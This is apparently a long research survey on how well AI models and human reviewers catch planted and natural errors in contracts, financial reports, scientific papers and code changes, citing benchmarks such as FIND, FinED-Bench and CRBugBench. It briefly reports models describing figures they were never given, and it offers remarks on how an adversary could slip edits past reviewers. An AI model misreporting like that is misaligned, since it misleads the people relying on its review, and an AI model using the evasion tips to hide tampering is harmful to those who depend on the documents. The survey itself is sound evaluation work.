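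The other comparison, from April 2026, comes from Ivo, which sells contract review software. Ivo's product, Claude for Word and a lawyer from a large American firm each reviewed 19 real contracts, and three other lawyers scored the reviews without knowing who had produced them. The lawyer scored 4.56 out of 10, Ivo's product 4.52 and Claude for Word 3.50. The lawyer took about half an hour per contract and Ivo's product less than three minutes. One lawyer is too small a sample to represent the profession. The scores also measure the overall quality of a review, so a reviewer could score well and still miss an altered cap.

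Lawyers who did not help prepare the ContractScrub contracts could review them in the time they would normally have before a signing. This would provide the missing figure for human performance and test the answer key, because these lawyers might find errors that the original nine overlooked.

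## Financial reports: planted inconsistencies and the effect of length

Financial reports repeat their figures more than contracts do. A company's quarterly revenue may appear in the summary, a table and the management commentary, and these figures have to agree. Altering one of them usually creates a contradiction, so a reviewer without the original report has a fair chance of finding the edit if the reviewer can match up the passages that state the figure.

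Experts told Lovering and colleagues that checking only the tables in an annual report takes about four hours, and that a full check can take a large team weeks. Their benchmark, FIND, tests whether models could do some of this checking, using documents that each contain one planted inconsistency.

FIND has 500 documents, and 375 of them are for testing, with 75 from each of five sources. The sources are US labour statistics reports, presale reports (which assess bonds before they go on sale), quarterly company reports, disclosures by towns and school districts that issue bonds, and non-fiction books. The median length is 35,000 tokens, nearly 50% longer than the supply agreement, and a quarter of the documents exceed 78,000 tokens.

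A table in one bond disclosure gives a school district's enrolment by level. The figures for 2019–20 are 180, 1,507, 1,174, 838 and 1,509, which add up to 5,208, but the table gives the total as 5,155. The columns for the next three years add up correctly. The wrong total looks plausible, so a reviewer has to add up the figures to find the error.

Just over half of the planted errors (204) are numeric, like this one. Another 108 are structural, such as a sentence about part-time workers that refers readers to a table on a different subject. The other 63 are conceptual. In one, a company classifies revenue it expects to recognise in more than a year as a short-term liability. A reviewer needs some knowledge of accounting to spot this error.

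On average, a document of 63,000 tokens contains about five passages that reveal an error, each 11 tokens long. Together they make up less than 0.1% of the text.

### Recall on short and long documents

GPT-5 had the highest average recall of the 11 models in the original study, at 64 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61 percent. Newer results come from *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) by Kensho, the AI company owned by S&P Global whose researchers built FIND.

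| Source | Average length (tokens) | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Bond presale reports | 12,000 | 49% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company reports | 63,000 | 20% | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 23% | 52% | 63% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 21% | 43% | 60% |
| All documents | 63,000 | 39% | 64% | 76% |

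Newer models did substantially better. GPT-5.5 missed 40 percent of the errors in bond disclosures, compared with 57 percent for GPT-5, and even the small GPT-5.4 mini beat GPT-5 overall, with a score of 67 percent. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current models may well find more errors.

Models that perform similarly on short documents can differ widely on long ones. Claude 4 Sonnet came within four points of GPT-5 on the short labour reports but was 53 points behind on the longer quarterly company reports. A company that tests a reviewer on ten-page samples could therefore badly misjudge how well that reviewer will do on a full filing.

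Lovering and colleagues regressed recall on document length, controlling for document source and error type. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall fell by 2.6 percentage points per additional 10,000 tokens. At that rate, compared with a 10,000-token document, recall would be less than four points lower on the supply agreement and 23 points lower on a 100,000-token document.

By this estimate, length doesn't explain the whole gap between the sources. The researchers cut off every input at 105,000 tokens, so the average bond disclosure was at most 95,000 tokens longer than the average labour report. Length would then account for at most 25 of the 44 points between GPT-5's scores on the two. The labour reports are also simpler, with few tables and straightforward analysis. GPT-5 did better on quarterly company reports than on presale reports, although the company reports are five times as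 long.

Lovering and colleagues caution that the relation is correlational. Longer documents differ from shorter ones in many ways, and a regression can adjust only for the differences that the researchers recorded.

Another limitation is that the experts planted most of the errors in the first half of a document, and the relevant passages are on average 30 percent of the way through. Kensho lists late passages among the models' remaining weaknesses, so recall would probably be lower if the errors were spread evenly. In the supply agreement, the insurance schedule that contradicts the altered cap is on page 52 of 60.

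The models had up to 20,000 tokens for each response and usually used far fewer, so the limit did not cut their answers short. They may still have stopped searching too soon. Excluding any match with the planted error, GPT-5 reported an average of 1.7 problems per labour report and 4.0 per bond disclosure, although the bond disclosures were about ten times as long. Asking the model to continue after its first list, or to review the document section by section, would show whether early stopping explains some of the misses.

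### Errors that nobody planted

GPT-5 also reported inconsistencies that did not match a planted error. Financial experts reviewed these reports for 25 documents from each source and judged that 52.5 percent identified a real inconsistency. Another 14 percent were helpful in other ways, such as by pointing out ambiguous wording. GPT-5 made 2.6 of these reports per document, so a reader would get about 1.4 that identify a real inconsistency and 1.2 that don't. If the planted errors it found are included, GPT-5's precision is roughly 62 percent.

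It did better on research papers. It produced 196 reports on 50 computational linguistics papers, and 136 of them identified inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Two of FIND's creators graded the reports, and they disagreed on about a third of them before discussing them. None of these inconsistencies changed a paper's conclusions.

For 25 of the papers, the researchers already knew of an inconsistency that the authors had corrected in a later version. The model found that inconsistency in 12 of them.

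Recall was far lower on 45 financial reports containing inconsistencies that analysts had come across during their work. The best models found only 7 to 11 percent of these inconsistencies. Most were in long tables, and reviewers had to combine an average of 19 passages to establish each one, compared with five for the planted ones. A reviewer that can run code could add up each column with a short program, which should make this kind of error much easier to find.

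Unlike planted errors, the natural errors in a published report are also ones that its authors and proofreaders missed, so the easiest mistakes are already gone. An adversary who keeps only the edits that a first reviewer misses similarly filters out the easy ones. Recall on planted errors may therefore overestimate recall on both natural errors and these edits.

The models also found real problems that the low figures leave out. Experts graded GPT-5's reports on 25 of those 45 documents and judged about half of the reports correct. GPT-5 averaged four reports per document, so it found roughly two real problems in each, even though it missed nearly all of the inconsistencies on the analysts' list. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had a similar result with papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found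 only one of 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had identified, but they also found some that the evaluator had missed. People and models seem to overlook different errors, which is a good reason to use both on an important document.

Models also found some errors but missed another in Lovering and colleagues' own paper. In late drafts, models found five inconsistencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, flagged that a total of six hours for 420 documents did not match the stated 2.1 minutes per document. After several runs with several models, the researchers still found a table in the appendix with its columns in the wrong order.

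### FinED-Bench: fifteen kinds of error

FIND covers only contradictions, but *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu et al., 2026) tests a wider range of errors with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents that contain 4,123 planted errors. The documents average around 4,000 words and include research reports, tender announcements, insurance contracts and prospectuses.

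The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. General knowledge errors are ones that a non-expert could spot, financial knowledge errors require familiarity with the field, and financial reasoning errors require the reviewer to compare or calculate. Each level has five types of error. The table shows how GPT-4o, the best model on the main set, did on seven of the 15:

| Level | Example of a planted error | Recall | Precision |
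|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A date of April 31 | 91% | 43% |
| General knowledge | A blank where a land area should be | 74% | 55% |
| Financial knowledge | A construction period of 180 hours instead of 180 days | 90% | 74% |
| Financial knowledge | A coke price without the usual weekly change | 49% | 19% |
| Financial knowledge | A vague exception added to a rule | 0% | 0% |
| Financial reasoning | A deadline for bids that falls after their opening | 80% | 39% |
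| Financial reasoning | Parts that do not add up to their total | 22% | 6% |

The vague exception is the closest to an adversarial edit. In the original, a buyer may not impose unreasonable conditions on the winning bidder before signing the contract. The altered version adds "except in special circumstances", which lets the buyer impose them whenever it can call the circumstances special. The altered sentence reads like ordinary legal drafting, and GPT-4o got no credit for finding any error of this type.

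Of the two omissions in the table, GPT-4o more often found the one that leaves a sentence incomplete. Removing a land area leaves a gap before "square meters", and GPT-4o found 74 percent of these gaps. Removing the weekly change that follows a price leaves a complete sentence, so a reviewer has to know that reports normally include the change. GPT-4o found about half of these omissions, and four out of five times that it flagged a missing weekly change, it was wrong.

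These figures may understate what the model noticed, because it received credit only if it quoted the faulty sentence and chose the correct error type from the 15. When a document gave the scale of waste incineration in square metres per day, GPT-4o flagged the phrase but received no credit because it called the mistake a formatting error instead of a unit error.

GPT-4o may have had another advantage, because He and colleagues also used it to write the errors and check whether they fit their context. Five financial experts then reviewed the results and removed unsuitable ones.

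Two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of the documents for comparison. Their overall F1 score was 63.6, compared with 48.3 for GPT-4o, but they missed more errors. Their recall on the three levels was 61, 45 and 44 percent, compared with 79, 52 and 57 percent for GPT-4o. The students' F1 score was higher because 83 to 85 percent of their error reports were correct, compared with 28 to 43 percent of GPT-4o's. Someone worried about a hidden edit might still prefer the model if they had time to sort through its false alarms. Professional auditors would presumably do better than the students.

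On a smaller set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 had a recall of 50 percent and a precision of 57 percent. The recall is much lower than its 87 percent on FIND's labour reports, even though the instructions for FinED-Bench define every type of error and give examples. The benchmarks use different planted errors and different scoring methods, so the two recall figures are weak evidence of which documents are harder.

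Scores also fell on longer documents. The best F1 score was about 60 on industry research reports, which are short, and only 9.5 on bond prospectuses, where scores were lowest. But He and colleagues chose errors to suit each document type. Research reports mostly received wrong dates, units and calculations, while contracts and legal documents received conflicting clauses, wrong legal references and ambiguous phrases. Most models also had context windows of about 32,000 tokens or less, too small for the longest prospectuses. FIND gives better evidence about length because its regression adjusts for the type of error. The cut-off at 105,000 tokens shortened up to 83 of its 375 test documents, but the leading models still received every passage needed to detect the errors.

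The position of an error also affected detection here, but differently than in FIND. Most models did worst on errors in the middle of a document and best on those near the end, whereas Kensho found late passages difficult. An adversary would need to test the particular reviewer before relying on either pattern.

Some of the misses came from a lack of training for the task. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 18,000 short fragments of financial text, roughly half of which contained errors. Its F1 score on the full documents rose from 43 to 54 overall, and from 29 to 51 on conflicting statements. The documents were as long as before, so length alone can't have caused the earlier failures.

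### Whether length itself causes the misses

To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to plant one error and vary only the amount of text around it. Neither FIND nor FinED-Bench does this, but experiments on other tasks come close.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* seemed to isolate the effect of length by masking irrelevant tokens, which hides them from the model's attention but keeps their positions, and accuracy still dropped. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length caused the drop. In its retrieval tests on small models, accuracy was 96 to 99 percent with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, but only 48 to 54 percent when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves long gaps in the position numbering that never occur in training, so these gaps could have caused the drop in the first paper.

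Visible filler sometimes lowered accuracy, and for one model the type of filler mattered as well as the amount. On a test of academic knowledge, that model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 59.1 percent without filler, 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and only 36 percent when the filler was blank space.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested models on processing many separate items in one request. The researchers kept the number of items the same but padded each one with sentences such as "The grass is green", which more than doubled the length of the input. Success rates stayed about the same, so the number of items appears to affect performance more than the length of the input.

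These results suggest that long reports are difficult mainly because they contain more to check. The extra pages of a bond disclosure are nothing like neutral filler, since they are full of similar figures that may or may not have to agree. A report with n figures contains

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs of figures, so 100 figures make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 figures make 499,500. Most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the reviewer has to work out which ones do.

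Splitting a long report into chunks does not avoid the problem. In tests by He and colleagues, models did better with the whole document than with one chunk at a time, because a model that sees only one chunk cannot detect that a figure in it contradicts a figure in another. Sorting the material by subject might work better, for example by putting every mention of the liability cap together on one page and asking the model to compare them.

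Researchers could test the effect of length directly with FIND's own documents. They could cut a bond disclosure down to 10,000 tokens, keeping the planted error and all the passages needed to detect it, and then make three versions that restore the length with neutral filler, pages from an unrelated report, or the report's own pages. The conflicting passages would have to stay the same distance apart in every version. If recall fell even with neutral filler, length itself would be a cause. If it fell only when the report's own pages returned, the cause would be the number of related claims to compare.

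Tests should also vary the size of the error, because an adversary may settle for a small change. *FinVerBench* (2026) plants errors of known type and size in sets of balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements, and includes error-free sets to measure false alarms. Placing these statements in reports of different lengths would show whether an error must be larger for a reviewer to find it in a longer report.

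## Scientific papers: planted errors and peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks experts in the same field, called referees, to read it and report its weaknesses. This is close to an open review, since referees know the usual kinds of mistake but nobody tells them where to look. Medical journals have tested their own referees by sending them papers with planted errors, so we have good figures on how much people miss in scientific papers.

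### What human referees catch

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent referees of an emergency medicine journal a report of an invented drug trial that contained deliberate errors. The referees found about a third of the major errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68 percent of the referees did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the same year, Godlee and colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) had accepted. The journal's referees mentioned two of them on average.

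Schroter and colleagues published a larger trial in 2008, also with *BMJ* referees. The researchers took three reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. They removed anything that could identify the studies and added nine major errors. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average they found 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors, or 29 to 33 percent.

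Training does not seem to help referees much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 referees, some of whom attended workshops, studied a training package, worked with a mentor or received feedback from editors. None of this measurably improved the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. In the *BMJ* trial, referees spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training.

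These figures may understate what referees noticed, because a referee who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the other seven. But the editor learns only what is in the report, so the low figures still measure how much protection the journal gets.

### Errors at three grades of severity

In the most detailed test of models, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve reviewers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code each counted as two, one given a one-sentence request for a referee's report and the other given 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code is an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and can also run programs and download papers. Three more came from other teams, and the last, Skepthical, is the researchers' own system, with separate modules for citations,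 mathematics, numbers and general problems.

With the full instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81 percent in the machine learning papers. Skepthical found 71 and 77 percent. Two small open models that other teams had trained for reviewing found less than 3 percent in either field. One of them was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, so training a small model to write like a referee is evidently not enough to make it good at finding errors.

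The best models' detection rates are about twice those of the *BMJ* referees, but the comparison is loose because many of the errors in the model study were wrong digits or symbols, while the medical papers had flaws in how a trial was run and reported. Giving models the altered *BMJ* papers would be a fairer test, although they might have memorized the published originals.

The next table shows how detection varied with the type and severity of the error. The figures are averages over all the reviewers except the two small open models.

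| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

A subtle numerical error changed one row of a table from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269. A blatant one changed "14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies" in an abstract to 140, although a table in the same paper lists 14. Reviewers found blatant errors more often than subtle ones in every row of the results, but detection did not rise steadily between those levels. This was most evident for general errors, where reviewers found subtle errors more often than clear ones.

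The subtle general errors were mostly slips such as "affect" for "effect", which a language model spots easily. The clear ones included invented evidence. In one paper, the researchers added that "shorter baselines showed visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks", though the paper reports no such checks. The sentence contradicts nothing else in the paper, so a reviewer has to look for the checks and notice that they are missing. Severity is therefore a poor measure of how hard an error is to find, and an adversary would look for edits that have a large effect but read as smoothly as this one.

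Citation errors were the hardest because most of them also leave the paper consistent. One astrophysics paper says that earlier work gave competitive limits on how readily dark matter particles annihilate "for several leptonic channels", meaning some of the ways they can do so. The altered version drops those words, so the earlier result seems to apply to every channel. Only someone who knows or looks up the earlier work can tell that the sentence now claims too much.

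With the full instructions, the three models together found 47 percent of the citation errors in machine learning, a field they appear to know better, and 17 percent in astrophysics. Part of the difference arose because more of the machine learning errors could be rejected from knowledge of the field alone, for example when a paper credited a famous method to the wrong source. This was true of 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues estimate that the models would still have found 40 percent in machine learning if the mix of errors had been the same in both fields. An adversary is therefore more likely to escape notice by misquoting an obscure source than a famous one.

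Each altered paper contained four errors, and a blatant one did not seem to distract reviewers from the rest. Reviewers found an error 47 percent of the time when the most obvious of the other three was subtle, 50 percent when it was clear and 45 percent when it was blatant. These differences are too small to be reliable. This is some evidence that a model does not stop looking after it finds one obvious mistake. The test did not measure how often reviewers would find an error that was alone in a paper.

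The papers were also short, with a median of 13 pages in astrophysics and nine in machine learning. The researchers capped them at 20 pages to save money. Recall on financial reports fell as the documents grew, so these rates may be too optimistic for a document as long as the 60-page supply agreement.

### Asking for a check

The instructions made a large difference to most reviewers. To find out which part mattered, Zubeldia and colleagues also wrote a 471-word version that named the four types of error and gave a brief example of each. The table shows the share of errors that each reviewer found.

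| Reviewer | Field | One sentence | 471 words | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |
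| Claude Code | Astrophysics | 28.8% | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| Claude Code | Machine learning | 34.4% | 66.7% | 73.3% |

Given the same one-sentence request, the best and worst of the three models were about 50 points apart in both fields. The full instructions cut the gap to 24 points in astrophysics and 30 in machine learning, mainly by helping Gemini. Its recall in machine learning rose from 11 to 51 percent, so Gemini could find many errors that it did not report in an ordinary review. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing in astrophysics, perhaps because it already checked numbers and formulas without being asked.

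The short version produced most of the improvement in most cases, so telling a model what kinds of error to look for seems to matter more than explaining how to look. But the instructions named exactly the kinds of error that the researchers had planted. The manufacturer does not know what kind of edit an adversary will choose, so it would have to write a broader list.

Adding even one sentence to the prompt can help models find more errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 machine learning papers with 145 planted errors. Each error contradicted something else in the paper. For instance, the speed-up was 2.5-fold in the abstract but 2.25-fold in the results. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when also told to check the numbers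 in the abstract against the results, and claims about figures against the figures themselves.

Even with the instruction, the models did not report 78 percent of the errors. In the ordinary reviews, neither model found any case where the researcher had reversed a trend, for example by changing "accuracy improves with depth" to "accuracy degrades with depth". Giving the models the figures as well as the text lowered detection and raised the scores they awarded. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

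### Tools that reviewers did not use

An agent with tools can check a sum by running a program instead of estimating the answer. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Claude Code did this only with detailed instructions. Given a one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any programs, and it found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.7 without tools. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 longer programs, and its recall on numerical errors in astrophysics rose from 42 to 91 percent. Its overall recall rose by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

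Claude Code could also download the papers that an astrophysics paper cited, but it never did. Skepthical's citation module always fetches the sources and compares them with the paper's claims about them. This gave Skepthical a recall of 47 percent on citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27 percent for Claude Code. Skepthical had no advantage in machine learning, where the models had already learned much of the literature.

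Compulsory checks can still miss errors if they cover only part of a document. The citation module picks about one statement per 10,000 characters, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. Most of the citation errors it missed were in statements it had never picked. The numerical module had the same weakness. If a program checks only ten of the 80 cross-references in a contract, it will probably miss one that an adversary changes at random. Checking all 80 would ensure that it at least examines the altered one.

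Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single request to one model with the full instructions took an average of two minutes and cost $0.55. Skepthical found hardly more errors than GPT-5.5 with the short, 471-word instructions, which scored 69 percent in astrophysics and 76 percent in machine learning. Its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms. Of the problems it reported in the unaltered papers, 3 percent were clearly false in astrophysics and 4 percent in machine learning, compared with 17 and 21 percent for GPT-5.5 with the short instructions.

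Reading a paper one passage at a time can also help a model find errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. One of the systems they tested, OpenAIReview, works passage by passage, comparing each one with its neighbours and with a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6 percent of the errors, compared with 59.8 percent when the same model was given the whole paper with a single request.

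This seems to conflict with the results on financial documents, where models did worse when they saw one chunk at a time. The running summary probably explains the difference, because it lets the model compare a passage with one it read many pages earlier. Another system, coarse, gives the sections to separate agents and then filters their comments. It found fewer errors than a single request did with all four of the cheaper models for which Nguyen and colleagues report its results. The filter may have removed correct findings along with the unimportant ones.

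### Omissions without the original

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* In the first version, the errors were so basic that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made them harder to find, partly by deleting text. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

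GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of any single system, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found the fewest, 30. All the systems together found 93. Three runs of the same model found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems. Zubeldia and colleagues also found that good reviewers can miss different errors. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical found a particular citation or numerical error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code did.

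This may help explain why Thomson Reuters gained so little from having its legal model review each contract three times. If repeated reviews by one model mostly miss the same errors, the money is better spent on a review by a different model than on another review by the same one.

No system found the remaining seven errors, all of which were omissions. One paper was missing its original statement that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions of data. Without this statement, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

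The omission is hard to spot because many honest papers never had such a statement. Models had an easier task in AbsenceBench, where they could compare the edited text with the original. Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the detection rate for omissions can't be calculated from the seven misses. He made the errors with Claude's help and only spot-checked them, so a few may not have been real errors.

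Human referees also overlook missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Referees in the *BMJ* trial caught a larger share of major errors, but the two studies used different papers.

One way to catch omissions is to check a document against a list of what it should contain. Medical journals already have such lists for reports of trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* mentions a trial in which an additional review based on these lists seemed to improve papers slightly, though the result was not conclusive. A similar list for supply agreements would catch the deletion of the whole liability clause, but not of an unusual exception negotiated for one contract, because nobody would have thought to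 list it.

### False alarms in reviews of papers

Litvak did not check whether the systems' other comments were correct, which makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At a lower reasoning setting, it found 66 errors and made 704 comments. Systems that found more errors generally made more comments. Some of the other comments must be about real weaknesses in the original papers, but an author would have to read every comment to find out which.

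Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms. For most reviewers other than the two small open models, fewer than 10 percent of reports on unaltered papers were clearly false. In astrophysics, the rate for the three models rose to between 17 and 27 percent with the 471-word instructions, but stayed between 3 and 6 percent with the full instructions. The extra detail therefore reduced false alarms there even when it did not help the model find more errors.

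Reports of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Among the stronger reviewers, 30 percent of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of reports about general problems. A scientist who receives a list of suspected errors therefore has the most reason to doubt the ones about equations.

These rates are less certain than the detection rates because there was no answer key. The judges agreed closely on whether a reviewer had found a planted error, with correlations of at least 0.9, but less on whether a general complaint about an unaltered paper was justified, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.58.

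Users of OpenAIReview also complain mainly about false alarms and trivial points. Nguyen and colleagues put the tool online and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. About 41 percent of the votes were unfavourable (a ratio of 1.44 favourable votes to 1 unfavourable). This share doesn't measure precision, because people who vote may not be typical users and an author may dislike a correct criticism, but it suggests that authors find many of the comments unhelpful.

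### Errors that survive a first check

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) made its test difficult by keeping only errors that a model had missed, much as a careful adversary would. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read machine learning papers and write changes that would undermine the main claims. GPT-5 first rejected about four fifths of its own errors as too easy. The researchers then gave each altered paper to a fresh session of GPT-5, told it that a claim had been undermined, and asked it to find the error. It found 726 of 1,358 errors (53 percent), which the researchers discarded.

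The finished test has 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models were told to look for errors and could return up to ten suspect passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1 percent of the papers. The error was among its first three passages in 19.2 percent of the papers and in first place in 9 percent. Someone who checked only the first three passages would miss about half of the planted errors the model found.

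GPT-5 found 31 percent of the errors that it had written itself and already missed once. The drop from 53 to 31 percent shows roughly how much recall falls when only errors missed once are kept. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the final test used PDFs instead of source files, allowed ten guesses and was scored more leniently. Still, an adversary can take little assurance from a single test in which the model misses an error, since the same model has almost a one in three chance of finding it on another attempt. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 28 percent of the same errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 14 percent.

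Faulty reasoning is also hard to detect. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, altered nearly 150 papers so that their findings, results or conclusions were no longer consistent. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, used 115 of these papers to test a small model that keeps a log, as it reads, of the paper's claims, which ones still need checking, and the evidence for or against them. The model reported 27 percent of the errors. The best of the other systems reported 21 percent, although it used a model about 50 times as large.

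ProReviewer recorded some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of its final review, so a user who also read the log would find them. The log shows that the model had registered these errors. In the radiology experiment, where models ignored a dangerous finding while describing a nodule, nobody could tell whether they had registered it.

### Why detection rates range from 12 to 81 percent

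The studies of scientific papers give very different impressions of how good models are, as these results show:

| Study | Reviewer and request | Planted errors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Two older open models, ordinary review | Contradictions, machine learning | 12% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | Four types, astrophysics | 12% |
| Fang and colleagues | ProReviewer, ordinary review | Faulty reasoning, machine learning | 27% |
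| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, up to ten suspect passages | Errors that a model had missed, machine learning | 39% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | Altered and deleted text, psychology | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, one passage at a time | Four types, eight fields | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, 978 lines of instructions | Four types, machine learning | 81% |

The figures do not contradict one another, because no two rows describe the same task. Comparisons that change only one thing show that a single difference can account for much of the range. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 raises recall by 49 points on the same astrophysics papers with the same request. Giving Gemini better instructions raises its recall by 40 points on the same machine learning papers. The choice of errors also matters, since Litvak's first set was too easy to separate good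 reviewers from bad ones.

Detection also depends on where an error falls in a paper's argument. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model map each paper, linking its main claims to the evidence and details behind them. They then planted 1,164 contradictions at various distances from the main claims. Their own review system, which reads a paper three times before writing, produced four reviews of each altered paper. When an error contradicted a main claim, the system caught it in at least one of the four reviews more than 70 percent of the time. Detection generally fell with distance from the main claims.

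The change blindness experiments suggested that an adversary does better to edit something peripheral, and these results indicate that this is also true when the reviewer is a model. A test with errors only in the abstract and conclusions would therefore overstate a reviewer's recall on the rest of the paper.

Teo and colleagues also tried their system on papers that authors had withdrawn because of a real mistake. It identified the stated mistake in 16 percent of them, or 26 percent when similar criticisms were counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, fields the system was not designed for, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match with a review. Even so, the result agrees with the low recall on natural errors in financial reports.

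## Code review: real bugs and deliberate tampering

Software projects keep a record of their real mistakes, which contracts and scientific papers mostly lack. Programmers store every earlier version of their code, and when they fix a bug they usually note what was wrong. Researchers can therefore test whether a model catches a real bug in the change that introduced it, without having to plant one.

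Programmers review code one pull request, or proposed change, at a time. A pull request has a title, a description, and a diff, which lists the added and removed lines. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the code. A reviewing agent is a model that receives the pull request and has tools to search the repository (all of the project's code and its history), open any file, and run the program or its tests.

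These tools matter because a bug may not be visible in the changed lines. Suppose the pump manufacturer's ordering program has a function that returns prices in dollars, and a developer changes it to return cents. The diff looks fine, but the code that writes invoices is in another file and still treats the prices as dollars, so customers receive bills a hundred times too high. An agent can catch this only if it looks for the other code that uses the function.

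### Tracing confirmed bugs to the change that caused them

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had confirmed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 public projects, and the median change affects 189 lines. Another 800 tasks come from two very large private repositories at one company, whose code was not in any model's training data.

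In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the developer fixed it. The agent sees the code as it was when the reviewer commented. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug and someone reported it later. For these, the researchers used version-control records to find the pull request that had last changed most of the lines altered by the fix. This method can select the wrong pull request, such as one that only tidied an already faulty line, so a language model checked each match and the researchers dropped the doubtful ones. They then inspected a sample of 40 bugs and judged that 37 were real and that a reviewer could have detected them.

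The agent receives the pull request and the repository, with all later history deleted. Nobody tells it that there is a bug, so this is an open review. The agent ranks its comments by severity, and three judge models decide by majority vote whether any comment describes the known bug. The main score counts only the first five comments, because developers have limited time to read comments.

### Improvement during 2026

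Claude Opus 5, the best of ten models, caught 71.9 percent of the public bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, caught 47.7 percent. The table shows how six of the models did on the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found only afterwards | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
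| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

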